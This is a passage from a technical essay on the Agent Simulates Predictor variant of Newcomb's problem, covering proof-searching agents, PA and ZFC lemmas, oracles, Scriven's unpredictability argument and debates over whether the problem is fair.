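5. PA proves that the box is empty. The agent finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

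The cases differ from step 1 onward. When the agent has ZFC, the lemma connects the agent's action to what the predictor can prove, so supposing that the agent one-boxes has a consequence for the box. When the predictor has ZFC, the lemma instead connects the forecast to what the agent can prove. The predictor can then work out how the agent will react to a full or an empty box, but the agent gets no proof that one-boxing would lead to a full box.

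PA cannot prove that if the agent one-boxes, the box is full. To do so, it would at least have to rule out a short ZFC proof that the agent two-boxes, but such a proof exists. If the agent one-boxed, ZFC would have proved something false, and PA cannot rule that out.

Slepnev's 2011 argument does not cover this agent, because PA cannot trace the steps of an agent that consults a halting oracle. LaVictoire's predictor can prove that PA is sound, so it can instead reason that any theorem the agent acts on must be true. A predictor with a finite proof bound therefore correctly predicts an agent with infinite computing power, and the agent still gets only $1,000.

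### Oracles on both sides

LaVictoire's second post, *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, was published on 6 June 2015 and is based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. LaVictoire notes that these problems can be set up in several ways, with less realistic versions allowing simpler proofs. In the most realistic version, both programs have finite proof bounds, one much larger than the other. The first post gives one program a finite bound and the other a halting oracle. The second post removes the finite bounds, so there is no need to keep track of proof lengths.

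The program with the stronger axioms still uses ZFC, but it now has a halting oracle, so it can find out whether ZFC proves a given statement. The other program needs even more computing power, which LaVictoire supplies through a system called PA+Π1.

A Π1 statement has the form "for every natural number n, φ(n)", where φ uses only bounded quantifiers. Bounded quantifiers, such as "for every number below n" or "for some number below 100", cover finitely many cases. A finite calculation can therefore check φ(n) for any particular n, but no finite number of these checks covers every n. "This program never halts" is a Π1 statement because it means that for every n, the program is still running after n steps. "PA is consistent" is another because it means that no natural number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction.

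PA+Π1 is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. "True" here means true of the ordinary natural numbers, called the standard model because other structures also satisfy PA's axioms. No ordinary program can list the added axioms, but a halting oracle can recognise them. To test a Π1 statement, one writes a program that halts if it finds a counterexample, then asks the oracle whether the program ever halts.

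A program that searches for proofs in PA+Π1 therefore has to consult a halting oracle. Determining whether such a search will ever succeed requires a second-level oracle, which determines whether programs that use a halting oracle halt. One side of the problem gets this second-level oracle for PA+Π1, and the other gets the ordinary halting oracle for ZFC.

The new lemma covers any statement φ that one can build from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not". For each such φ, ZFC proves

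φ if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ.

The right-to-left direction again uses soundness. ZFC proves that the ordinary natural numbers satisfy all the axioms of PA+Π1, so whatever PA+Π1 proves is true of them.

For the left-to-right direction, suppose that φ is true. Any such φ is equivalent to a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative consists of Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements joined by "and". At least one alternative is true, and so is every part of it. Its Π1 parts are axioms of PA+Π1. Each negated part states that some n has a property that a finite calculation can check. Since the part is true, such an n exists, and the calculation for that n gives a proof of the part in PA. PA+Π1 therefore proves every part of the alternative, and so proves φ. This whole argument can be formalized in ZFC.

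ZFC is stronger than the result requires. LaVictoire mentions a replacement, PA+Sound(PA), which adds to PA an axiom for each formula stating that PA proves no false instance of it. The post leaves one step to prove, that this system can also show PA+Π1 to be sound, but the idea is fairly simple. A proof of φ in PA+Π1 uses only finitely many of the extra axioms, which combine into a single true Π1 statement π. PA alone then proves "if π, then φ". By the soundness axioms, that conditional is true, and since π is true, so is φ.

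Both agents in this post run modal UDT, which is the same search for the best provable payoff, except that the agent uses its oracle to check whether each proof exists. The name comes from the modal logic of provability, which can describe how such agents behave. When an agent's oracle is about ZFC, its action depends on whether ZFC proves each of a few statements. A "no" answer is a Π1 statement, since it means that no number is the code of such a proof, and a "yes" is the negation of a Π1 statement. The lemma therefore covers "A()=1" and "A()=2".

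If the agent has ZFC, it can use the lemma to prove that the predictor will forecast correctly. It finds no proof that either action pays $1,001,000, or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. It finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. If the predictor has ZFC, it uses the lemma to prove that the agent will two-box whether the box is full or empty. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

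The post justifies the successful case by assuming that ZFC is consistent. That was enough in the first post, where ZFC could trace the agent's finite run, but here the agent uses an oracle and the argument needs a stronger assumption. Suppose that ZFC were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. It would then prove that ZFC proves everything, and so that the agent acts on the first option it asks about. If the agent asks about one-boxing before two-boxing, ZFC would prove that it one-boxes. ZFC would therefore refute "the agent two-boxes" and so prove "If the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000". The agent would find that theorem and two-box. Assuming that ZFC is sound rules this out, and Slepnev's own halting-oracle argument needed soundness for a similar reason.

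### Should the agent trust the predictor?

A commenter on the first post suggested that two-boxing might be right in LaVictoire's failing case, where, as in Slepnev's model, the agent's system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. One-boxing makes sense in Newcomb's problem because the prediction tends to match the choice. An agent that cannot rule out that the predictor's axioms are contradictory has less reason to expect a match, and it can already prove what is in the box.

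According to the same comment, the result was still worrying because the agent's system proves that one-boxing pays $0 but does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the only trouble were that the agent could not tell whether to trust the predictor, one might expect the system to prove neither. If the system could prove that the agent would not one-box, one might expect it to prove both, since a false premise implies anything.

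The agent can always prove that one-boxing pays $0, because PA can trace the predictor's run and show that the box is empty. If the agent could also prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, it would one-box before looking for smaller payoffs. It would then get nothing, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA is sound, then, the agent cannot prove the $1,000,000 payoff, however reliable the predictor is.

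The second post's version gives a further reason to doubt that the agent two-boxes only because it cannot prove the predictor's system consistent. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement, so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π1. The agent in that version can then prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but it still two-boxes.

The objection could be restated in terms of soundness, since a consistent system can still prove false things about what an agent will do, and the agent in that version cannot prove that ZFC is sound. Giving the agent both advantages tests this restated objection. Suppose the agent searches ZFC up to a very large bound, while the predictor searches PA up to a small one and leaves the box empty if it finds no proof. The agent can now prove that everything the predictor proves is true, but this doesn't help, because the predictor cannot find a proof of either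 action. If it could, the agent would find the same proof, since ZFC can prove anything that PA can, and would do the opposite, like the 2010 agent. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent traces the predictor's run and two-boxes for $1,000.

The table compares Slepnev's version with LaVictoire's four. It separates the advantage of more computing power from that of stronger axioms. This distinction largely disappears in later models based on logical induction, where running longer also improves an agent's judgement of what is true.

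| Version | More computation | Stronger axioms | What the agent does | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev, 2011 | Agent (proof bound M, much larger than N) | Predictor (extra axiom that the agent's system is consistent) | Two-boxes | $1,000 |
| LaVictoire's first post, agent trusts predictor | Predictor (all proofs in PA) | Agent (ZFC up to length N) | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| LaVictoire's first post, agent simulates predictor | Agent (all proofs in PA) | Predictor (ZFC up to length N) | Two-boxes | $1,000 |
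| LaVictoire's second post, agent trusts predictor | Predictor (second-level oracle for PA+Π1) | Agent (halting oracle for ZFC) | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| LaVictoire's second post, agent simulates predictor | Agent (second-level oracle for PA+Π1) | Predictor (halting oracle for ZFC) | Two-boxes | $1,000 |

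## How does predicting by simulation differ from predicting by proof?

In Slepnev's model and in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a predictor correctly forecasts an agent that has more computing power than it does. It could not do this by simulation, because a simulator reproduces its target's run step by step and so needs at least as many steps as the target. A proof can skip most of those steps if the target's design already determines what it will return.

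### The cost of each method

The program below does a long calculation and then compares two payoffs, roughly as the ASP agent does.

```
def B():
    x = 0
    for i in range(10**12):
        x = (x*x + i) % 1000001
    one_box = x
    two_box = x + 1000
    return 1 if one_box > two_box else 2
```

Count one step for each pass through the loop and one for each of the four instructions outside it. Running B() then takes 1,000,000,000,004 steps. A simulator with a budget of a million steps gets through about a millionth of the run and learns nothing about the answer. A proof needs only four lines:

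1. The loop makes a fixed number of passes, so it ends and leaves some number in x.
2. Whatever that number is, x + 1000 is greater than x.
3. So the test in the last instruction fails.
4. So B() returns 2.

The proof never uses the value of x. If the loop made 10¹⁰⁰ passes, no physical computer could finish the simulation, but the same four-line proof would still be valid.

If the last instruction instead made B() return 1 when x is even and 2 when x is odd, the answer would depend on the exact value of x, and there might be no quicker way to find it than to run the loop. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) lists it among the reasons perfect prediction is impossible. A weak predictor can therefore forecast a strong agent reliably only if the agent's choice does not depend on the details of its long calculation.

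Finding a proof also takes time. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than 10²⁹⁵ strings of up to 200 symbols, so running B() would be much faster than trying them all in search of a proof about it. In ASP, however, simulating the agent would always take the predictor longer than finding its proof, because the agent's search is long enough to include a trace of the predictor's whole search.

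### Two programs that simulate each other

Suppose the agent and the predictor each begin by simulating the other to the end. The agent is then simulating a predictor that is simulating an agent, and so on, and neither ever returns an answer. If the agent finished in a steps and the predictor in p, then a would be at least p + 1, because the agent does something besides the simulation, and p would be at least a + 1 for the same reason. So a would be at least a + 2, which is impossible for any finite number.

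A time limit ends the regress of mutual simulation, but it may leave one program with no answer about the other. Suppose the predictor stops after 1,000 steps and forecasts two-boxing by default. An agent with 10,000 steps can simulate the predictor's whole run and learn the forecast, but the predictor has learned nothing about the agent. If the predictor instead looks for a short proof of what the agent will do, it never has to run the agent, and both programs can finish with an answer.

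### Does reliable prediction require a copy?

In the 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Scott Aaronson argued that anyone who can reliably predict your choice in Newcomb's problem must be running a copy of you, because you could base your choice on anything in your mind. He imagines someone who, in front of the boxes, remembers a summer camp, a counselor and a forbidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in their names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. The predictor has to foresee the memory and the counting to foresee that choice. Aaronson calls predicting your choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about you.

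If so, you cannot tell whether you are the real person or the copy in the predictor's simulation. Even a causal reasoner then has a reason to one-box, provided that the copy also wants the real person to end up rich. Suppose you assign probability s to being the copy. If you are the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If you are not, one-boxing costs you $1,000. One-boxing is better whenever s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, which means s is greater than 1 in 1,001.

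Aaronson returned to the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, which reached the idea independently, adds two qualifications. The argument requires the copy to be conscious, and a copy is sure to be conscious only on a functionalist view of the mind. Copying a brain may also be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how it works. Neither qualification makes much difference to agents that are programs. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that a predictor could easily duplicate the state of an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer.

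Readers of the 2005 post doubted that prediction requires a copy. One suggested that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain, since it has to forecast only one choice. Aaronson replied that the choice could depend on any other part. Another reader objected that people have limited computing power and cannot make a choice depend on just any aspect of their experience. The first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

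That last suggestion is close to what the ASP predictor does. If every reliable predictor had to run a copy of the agent, ASP could not arise, because its predictor is too weak to run one. But Aaronson's argument is about choosers like the second version of B(), whose answer depends on whether a number is odd or even. The ASP agent is like the first version because it takes both boxes whatever the result of its calculation, so the predictor can ignore nearly everything that happens inside it.

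ASP also removes Aaronson's reason for one-boxing. The agent knows the predictor cannot be running a copy of it, so s is zero. A causal reasoner that one-boxes in the ordinary problem because it might be the copy would two-box in ASP and get $1,000.

### Can the agent prove the predictor wrong?

An agent that can compute the prediction of its choice could do the opposite. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used this possibility to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. Scriven's chooser wants to falsify the prediction more than it wants any of the options for its own sake. It also knows everything that the predictor knows about it, and can work out what this information implies before it must choose. If the information implied that the chooser would take a particular option, the chooser would work that out and take a different one.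 The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

Keeping the prediction secret makes no difference, since the chooser never needs to hear it. Learning more about the chooser doesn't help the predictor either, as long as the chooser learns the same things. Scriven compared this with Gödel's theorem, where strengthening a proof system always leaves some new statement it cannot prove. The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to people, and Scriven noted that programming a computer to behave this way would be simple.

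Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument needs both parties to have enough time. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. If the chooser runs out, it never learns the prediction and cannot deliberately falsify it. But how much each party must calculate depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. If each party simulates the other, the premise is false, because each would have to do more calculation than the other.

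They argue that Scriven has shown that for any given predictor there could be a chooser who calculates more and escapes prediction. Essential unpredictability would require a single chooser who could escape every possible predictor, and this does not follow from what Scriven has shown. They also consider a chooser with no limit on how much it can calculate. If a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, the two would calculate forever.

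In ASP, the agent and the predictor both finish computing only because the agent doesn't try to make the prediction false. If it did, a sound predictor that the agent could simulate would never find a proof of what the agent will do, because the agent would learn the prediction and do something else. The predictor would then have to simulate the agent, which takes far more steps than the predictor can run.

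### Which forecasts can come true?

Later writers call Scriven's puzzle the paradox of predictability, and some set the question of speed aside. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red and a green light that receives a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other. If the predictor has to give its prediction to the box, extra time and computing power don't help. Ismael distinguishes this from Scriven's version, where the chooser simulates the predictor and it matters who can calculate faster. As in Scriven's version, nobody tells the agent in ASP the forecast, but the agent has so much more computing power than the predictor that it is certain to find out.

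Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the puzzle to an equation. Let P be the prediction, and let f(P) be what the target does once it knows that the prediction is P. A correct prediction has to satisfy

P = f(P).

For a device that always does the opposite of what the predictor announces, the equation becomes P = not-P, which has no solution. The predictor may still know what will happen. If it must announce "green" when it finds no solution, it can work out that the light will be red, but announcing "red" would make that false. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that a predictor that keeps its prediction secret may still reveal it by acting on it. Newcomb's predictor has to act on its prediction by filling the box or leaving it empty, and an agent that can simulate the predictor learns which it did.

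Rummens and Cuypers contrast the defiant device with a fatalist one, which does whatever it learns it will do and so makes any prediction true. The table shows their equation applied to both devices, the ASP agent, and a program that always one-boxes.

| Agent | If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing | Forecast that comes true | Payoff when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither | None possible |
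| Fatalist | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| ASP agent | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Always one-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |

Scriven conceded that the unpredictability argument does not apply to someone with no wish to falsify the prediction. The ASP agent wants only money. It would contradict a forecast of one-boxing, because taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. To contradict a forecast of two-boxing, it would have to take only the empty box and give up $1,000, so the predictor can be correct by forecasting two-boxing.

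Slepnev's agent contradicts only those short proofs about its own action that are in its own formal system, so it doesn't contradict the predictor's proof, which relies on an extra axiom.

### Limits on every predictor

Defiance is one case of a more general limit. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that for every device that predicts, observes or remembers things about the universe it is part of, there is some yes-or-no question it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. One such question is whether the device will answer "no". Answering "yes" is wrong because the device did not answer "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it did. Neither more computing power nor being given the correct answer in advance removes the limit. Alan Turing used the same construction to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Dorst explains in *Laws,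 Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a program that could do this would fail on another program that asks it for a verdict and then does the opposite.

Wolpert also proved that, for any particular question, a device could exist that answers it correctly, and he remarked that the general limit is often irrelevant in practice. The ASP predictor only has to answer one question about one agent, whose choice would be the same under either forecast.

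Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that no such limit resolves Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers are describing different games. Let y be your choice and g the predictor's forecast. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls P(g given y), the probability of each forecast given each choice, and you control only P(y). In the two-boxer's game, you control P(y given g), so you can make your choice independent of the forecast, and the predictor controls only P(g).

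These descriptions usually conflict. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever option you take, and you take each option half the time. Then you one-box 90% of the time when the forecast is one-boxing, but only 10% of the time when it is two-boxing. Your choice is therefore correlated with the forecast, but the two-boxer's game requires them to be independent. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, so Wolpert and Benford regard the stipulation of a perfect predictor as a distraction. They conclude that the problem has no answer until someone says which game is being played.

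Wolpert and Benford's proof allows two exceptions. The descriptions are compatible if you are certain to one-box or certain to two-box, because a choice that never varies cannot depend on the forecast. The ASP agent is certain to two-box, so it would make the same choice whatever the forecast was, and its predictor is always right about it. The other exception is a program that always one-boxes. Wolpert and Benford note that this is the better of the two choices, since it pays $1,000,000 when the predictor is perfect.

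## Is two-boxing a mistake here, and is the problem a fair test?

The ASP agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Since the opaque box is empty, that is the most it could have taken, so its choice isn't obviously a mistake. One defence of the choice, that the agent cannot prove the predictor's system consistent, depends on which axioms the agent and the predictor have. Other defences apply whatever the axioms are, and some come from people who one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

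### Is the predictor a rock?

In the comments on his post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Slepnev listed ASP among five open problems in decision theory and thought it obvious that you would not want to two-box there. Nesov replied that the predictor might as well be a rock. A rock marked "two-boxing" gives the same forecast whatever the agent does, and an agent that finds an empty box beside it should take the $1,000. According to Nesov, the agent loses only because whoever wrote the problem argues that the rock has to carry this marking, and that argument plays no part in how the predictor makes its forecast.

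Drescher agreed that the forecast does not depend on the agent's decision in the sense of "depend" that UDT then used, but asked whether that is the right sense to use in making decisions. UDT's own verdict is not enough to answer that question. A causal decision theorist could defend two-boxing in the ordinary problem in the same way, by saying that the forecast does not causally depend on the choice. Supporters of UDT reject that defence because they think causal dependence is the wrong kind.

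Nesov answered that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might be strong enough to cover ASP too, and thought that the case against two-boxing suffered from "explicit dependence bias". When Slepnev said that a human could win where UDT could not, Nesov replied that these were two unrelated decision problems, one with a UDT agent and an empty box, the other with a simple one-boxer and a full box. Anyone can invent a separate problem for each program and choose the payoffs, but those payoffs don't show how well a program chooses. For Nesov, the only consequences that count are those an agent can work out given the agent it already is and the situation it is already in.

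Nesov's own example of a choice with such consequences was deciding which AI to build. This is a large concession, because a programmer who knew that an agent would face ASP would not build the one in Slepnev's model. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make a similar distinction for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. A programmer who can change one program after the copying but before it moves should make it defect, while one writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate. In ASP, reprogramming a one-boxer after the predictor has filled the box gains $1,000, while writing a simple one-boxer instead of the UDT agent gains $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, claim that agents using their theory, a close relative of UDT, always act as they would have precommitted to act, a standard that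 two-boxing in ASP fails to meet.

In 2023, Dai rejected the comparison with a rock because the predictor reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent. A rock would make the same forecast for every program, but this predictor fills the box for the program whose only instruction is to one-box. Nesov had by then come to prefer a version of ASP in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and how to use the result. The agent therefore has partial control over whether the forecast depends on its choice.

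The reader who thought the problem in the 2011 post contradicted itself ended up with a similar idea. Slepnev had answered that the predictor is correct throughout, and asked where it was supposed to have gone wrong. The reader got confused trying to explain, then started again and argued that running a program that contains an accurate description of you does not mean you have already made up your mind. If it did, you would have made the real choice earlier, and the question of what you should have chosen then would be an ordinary Newcomb's problem. But the agent in Slepnev's model has no earlier choice to make, because it always finishes its search before it picks an action.

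### Drawing the problem as a game

Slepnev's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014) represents decision problems as trees. A play starts at the root and ends at a payoff, and at each fork either chance or the player picks the branch. The player cannot tell apart forks in the same information set, so one rule has to cover all of them. The solution is the policy with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree. This gives UDT's answers to counterfactual mugging and to Dai's game with two copies, but Slepnev wrote that it could not represent ASP, because "logical uncertainty is the whole point" of that problem. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you have not computed, such as what the predictor's program will return.

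A commenter called lackofcheese drew a tree for ASP anyway. In it, the predictor makes its forecast, and the agent then acts knowing the forecast. The agent has one information set for each forecast, so it has four policies. The commenter assumed that the predictor is right about any agent that does the same thing whatever the forecast. The problem doesn't specify what the predictor would forecast for the other two policies, so the commenter used unknown probabilities. Let x be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for an agent that always does what the predictor forecasts, and let y be the same probability for an agent that always does the opposite.

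| If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing | Probability of a one-boxing forecast | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | x | x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | y | y × $1,001,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows the forecast can never expect more than $1,000,000, and expects that much only if x is 1. An agent that defies the forecast gets $1,001,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. Defiance therefore beats unconditional one-boxing when

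y × 1,001,000 > 1,000,000, which means y > 1000/1001.

The best policy is therefore to one-box whatever the forecast, unless the predictor would forecast one-boxing for a defiant agent more than about 99.9% of the time. All of those forecasts would be wrong, but a predictor could still behave like this, for example if it filled the box whenever it couldn't work out what an agent would do. The commenter guessed that x and y are both 0 on the usual reading of ASP, in which case no other policy pays more than $1,000. The tree leaves out agents that randomize, because a predictor might treat them differently.

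The commenter also said that being able to simulate the predictor is no different from having transparent boxes. In the transparent problem, the predictor fills the box for an agent that follows the forecast and leaves it empty for one that defies it, so the tree is the same with x = 1 and y = 0. Slepnev found this interesting and suggested restating ASP in the same way, so that an agent could not cause a paradox by doing the opposite of the forecast.

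The commenter thought a predictor that searches for proofs could work much like this. Suppose it fills the box if and only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and its system has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if the box is full. The system can then prove that if "the agent one-boxes" is provable, the agent does one-box. By Löb's theorem, it proves that the agent one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box if its proof bound is large enough. Slepnev doubted that every predictor could work out every truth about the agent. The agent in his model also doesn't meet the assumption that it one-boxes if the box is full, because it would two-box if it proved that the box was full.

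Slepnev's main objection was that logical uncertainty "has to be tackled head on", rather than left unspecified in diagrams. In the tree, both forecasts are possible and the agent observes which one occurs. But the predictor's program in ASP can return only one forecast, so one of the two branches is logically impossible. Slepnev had raised the same problem with the commenter's tree for a counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. That tree gave the right answer, but Slepnev asked what would happen in the impossible branch if someone calculated the digit by a different method. The calculation might give the same false digit, or it might "blow up the calculator".

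The commenter accepted part of this. People can agree on the best policy for a given diagram, but they still need a theory that tells them which diagram to draw. Nesov's rock corresponds to a different tree, in which the forecast is one-boxing with some probability q that is the same for every policy. Unconditional one-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and unconditional two-boxing $1,000 more, whatever q is. Drescher and Nesov were in effect disagreeing about which of these trees to use.

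Functional decision theory faces the same question. Its agent imagines its decision function returning a different output, and imagines everything that depends on that function changing too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare holding the forecast fixed to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Their agent can look at a full transparent box, imagine taking both boxes, and imagine the box empty as a result. An agent that reasoned this way about a forecast it had computed would one-box in ASP. But someone has to give the theory a graph showing what depends on the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor needs only to follow the agent's argument for one-boxing, which is some reason for the graph to show the ASP predictor's forecast as depending on the function. There is no general method for deciding such cases, and Soares and Fallenstein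 wrote in 2015 that a satisfactory theory of these hypotheticals did not yet exist.

### Does the problem punish a way of thinking?

Perhaps the agent loses because the problem is unfair. Causal decision theorists have long said this about Newcomb's problem, where they think the predictor rewards irrationality. In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a fair problem as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. It would be unfair if a mind reader paid $1,000,000 only to followers of evidential decision theory, or only to people who would two-box in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had not found an intuitively fair problem where their theory loses to a rival, so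 whether ASP is fair matters to their case.

It is hard to define exactly what makes a problem fair. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, yet Fiona always loses, while other agents may win. To compare Fiona fairly with a second agent, we would have the second agent play against a copy of itself, but nobody has a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

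*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code, which makes it easy to write an unfair opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The paper's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and its JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. The two behave identically towards every opponent in the class the paper studies. An opponent outside that class could be written to cooperate only with programs that have FairBot's exact code. It would defect against JustBot, although both programs cooperate with it.

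In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong accepted that Newcomb's problem is fair but doubted that ASP is, because its predictor can follow the agent's algorithm only up to a certain level of complexity. Suppose one agent is a program with the single instruction to one-box, and another one-boxes after a calculation that the predictor cannot follow. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it is unsure, the first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing for the same choice.

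A reader of the 2011 post noticed that the payoff in ASP does not depend only on the agent's final decision, and Slepnev agreed. The reader still thought ASP was more reasonable than a problem that rewards agents for picking options alphabetically. An agent that maximizes its payoff could win the alphabetical problem only if it stopped maximizing, but the reader thought a proof-searching agent might be able to win ASP without doing so.

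The game tree hides this objection because it assigns each policy a single expected payoff, regardless of how the agent computes that policy. In reply to Leong, Slepnev described three classes of problems that are fair to UDT and basically equivalent to one another: one-player game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. ASP fits none of them, and Slepnev agreed that it did not seem fair "in spirit". But Slepnev had not managed to define a fair class made up of ordinary programs, and left open whether someone else could.

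One commenter on the 2011 post proposed a rule that would exclude ASP. Under this rule, the world program receives a strategy, which is a complete map from observations to decisions. A predictor inside the world may examine the strategy, but not the decision theory that produced it. The ASP predictor breaks the rule because it reasons from the fact that the agent uses UDT. Another reader replied by asking how anyone could enforce this separation, since we don't get to choose the real world, and a world might contain a copy of the agent's code with every symbol renamed, running inside several layers of emulators.

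Dai preferred a different test, under which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Dai said ASP passes because it distills a difficulty in bargaining, where a weak player can gain from a strong player's ability to predict it. Leong replied that real problems can be unfair too, as in games where becoming too rational gives the other players a reason to get rid of you. Leong had asked only whether ASP belonged to a class of problems in which one algorithm could always get the best result, not whether ASP was worth studying.

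Dai saw no reason to define a class of problems that leaves ASP out, since it seemed possible to do well there without doing badly elsewhere. Leong suspected that doing well in such problems means doing badly in others. Dai replied that if one theory does well only in problems like ASP and another does well only in the rest, a third theory could work out which kind of problem it faces and apply the right one, so it would do well in both.

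Dai's argument requires the agent to do more than recognize the problem. The predictor has to forecast what the combined program will do, so the step that sorts the problems must be simple enough for the predictor to follow. The agent must also settle on one-boxing before it computes the forecast, or else ignore the forecast. The argument shows that an agent can succeed in ASP without doing worse on other problems, but only if it can meet these conditions. Even then, sorting does not protect a program from an opponent that singles out its exact code.

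Another participant in the discussion thought that a problem is unfair if its predictor is physically impossible, such as one that never makes a mistake. ASP does fairly well by this standard, because its predictor needs only a short argument about the agent. In Slepnev's formal version, the agent is the unrealistic party because its search is so long.

Jessica Taylor replied to Leong that ASP is fair under some formal notions of fairness. Taylor imagined a long series of ASP problems in which the agent and the predictor both know what happened in the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. So only the policy matters in the long run, although an impatient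 agent might still have reason to two-box. Drescher's original predictor has no such history to learn from.

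## Can a proof-searching agent be repaired so that it one-boxes?

A program that always one-boxes wins ASP, but Slepnev did not count that as a solution. Discussing a close relative of ASP, Slepnev explained that a solution should be a single agent that handles every sufficiently similar problem. One such problem might swap the outputs so that 1 means two-boxing and 2 means one-boxing, and a program that always returns 1 would then fail. Another might add spaces and comments to the copy of the agent's code inside the world program. Several people therefore kept the search for proofs and changed which proofs the agent looks for, when it stops searching, or what it does with the results.

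### Choosing how long to think

In 2011, a reader suggested that the agent disregard its long proofs. The reader had in mind proofs that use their own length as a premise, so that the payoff of an action would depend on the length of the proof. The reader wasn't sure this would work, and Slepnev's agent had no rule for acting on such a result.

The obvious repair is to make the agent ignore every proof longer than some limit. If the limit is high enough to allow a proof that traces the predictor's run, the rule changes nothing. If it is lower, the agent no longer learns what is in the box, but it still needs a short proof that one-boxing leads to a full box. The right limit also depends on the predictor, so the agent has to work it out from the world program.

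In March 2012, Slepnev described an agent that does this in a simpler problem, and gave Dai much of the credit. The predictor in that problem simulates the agent for N steps and assumes that it will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that thinks for too long therefore finds the opaque box empty. Slepnev's agent looks for theorems of roughly this form:

if A() returns a in fewer than g(L) steps, then U() returns u

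Here L is the length of the longest proof the agent relies on, and g(L) is an upper limit on its running time if it stops searching at that point. When the agent acts on such a theorem, it chooses its running time along with its action, and it makes both parts of the condition true by returning a within that limit.

The agent succeeds only if N is large compared with the length of its shortest description. A proof about the world program has to quote the program, which contains N. If N is a random number that can't be described more briefly than by writing out its digits, the proof is at least log₂ N bits long. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that tries them all needs more than N steps, and the predictor runs out of time before the agent finishes. This problem doesn't arise if N is huge but has a short description. For example, if L is 1,000 and g(L) is about 10^(10^1000),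 a predictor with N = 10^(10^(10^10)) has more than enough time for the agent to finish.

The agent wins this game by using less computation than the predictor has. Stopping early is not enough in ASP, because the predictor looks for a proof instead of running the agent. The predictor needs a short proof of what the agent will do, and the agent needs a reason to think that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find that proof.

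### Doing what it has proved it will not do

Slepnev and Nesov took a different approach in December 2011. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent has no proof bound and uses its oracle to check what PA can prove. It follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
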